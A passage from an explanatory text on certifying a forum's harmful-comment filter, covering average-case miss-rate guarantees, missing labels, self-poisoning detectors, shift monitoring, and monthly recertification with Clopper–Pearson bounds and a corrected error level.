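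The guarantee covers only the average over past comments, not the next comment. The filter could miss many threats one week and make up for it by blocking nearly everything the next. If the scores become useless, the method can still meet its target by keeping the threshold near zero most of the time, which would make the forum almost unusable.

The method also needs labels for the comments the filter missed. As with a calibration set, if moderators overlook many of these comments, the true miss rate will be higher than the measured one.

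Some detectors avoid the need for labels by learning from their own decisions, which can compound their errors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep adding examples to their own reference data. The detectors added more wrong examples when the data contained more of them. In tests where inputs arrived in bursts, about 93% of the reference data ended up wrong. The forum would have a similar problem if it treated every comment that its filter allowed as harmless.

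### Detecting a shift and certifying again

The forum can look for a shift without any labels by comparing this month's scores, languages and topics with those in the calibration set. But a new slang word or a popular album can change the comments without affecting the miss rate, and a harmful shift can leave the scores almost unchanged. If a new kind of abuse makes up 0.1% of comments and the filter scores it near zero, as happened with the missed attacks in Biswas's study, the comparison won't distinguish it from the harmless comments.

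Bista and colleagues point out that monitoring can give a warning but can't make an old guarantee valid again. After a warning, the forum could send more comments to moderators until it has a new certificate. The lack of a warning is not enough reason to extend the old certificate.

The most reliable fix is to label a fresh sample. The forum freezes the filter, draws a random sample from all the comments members submitted in the past month, and has moderators label them. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to that month's comments, however much they differ from last year's.

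The rarer harmful comments are, the more comments moderators have to read to find them. About 5% of the forum's comments are harmful, so moderators have to read about 2,000 to find 100 harmful ones. On a site where only 0.1% are harmful, they would have to read about 100,000.

Moderators mostly review comments that the filter blocked or a user reported. If the forum saved work by using comments they had already reviewed, it would leave out those that the filter missed and nobody reported. Bista and colleagues warn of the same problem with harmless emails, where the confirmed examples come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' replies.

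Certifying every month also gives the forum more chances to be wrong. If δ is 5% each time, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year could be as high as 60%. The forum can keep that chance to at most 5% by dividing δ by 12. To certify that the filter misses at most 10% of harmful comments, the forum then needs a monthly sample of 53 harmful comments with no misses, instead of 29.

Each new certificate still describes the month its sample came from. Languages and topics may change slowly enough that the certificate is also a good guide to the next month, but a poster who finds wording that gets past the classifier can share it with others the same day.
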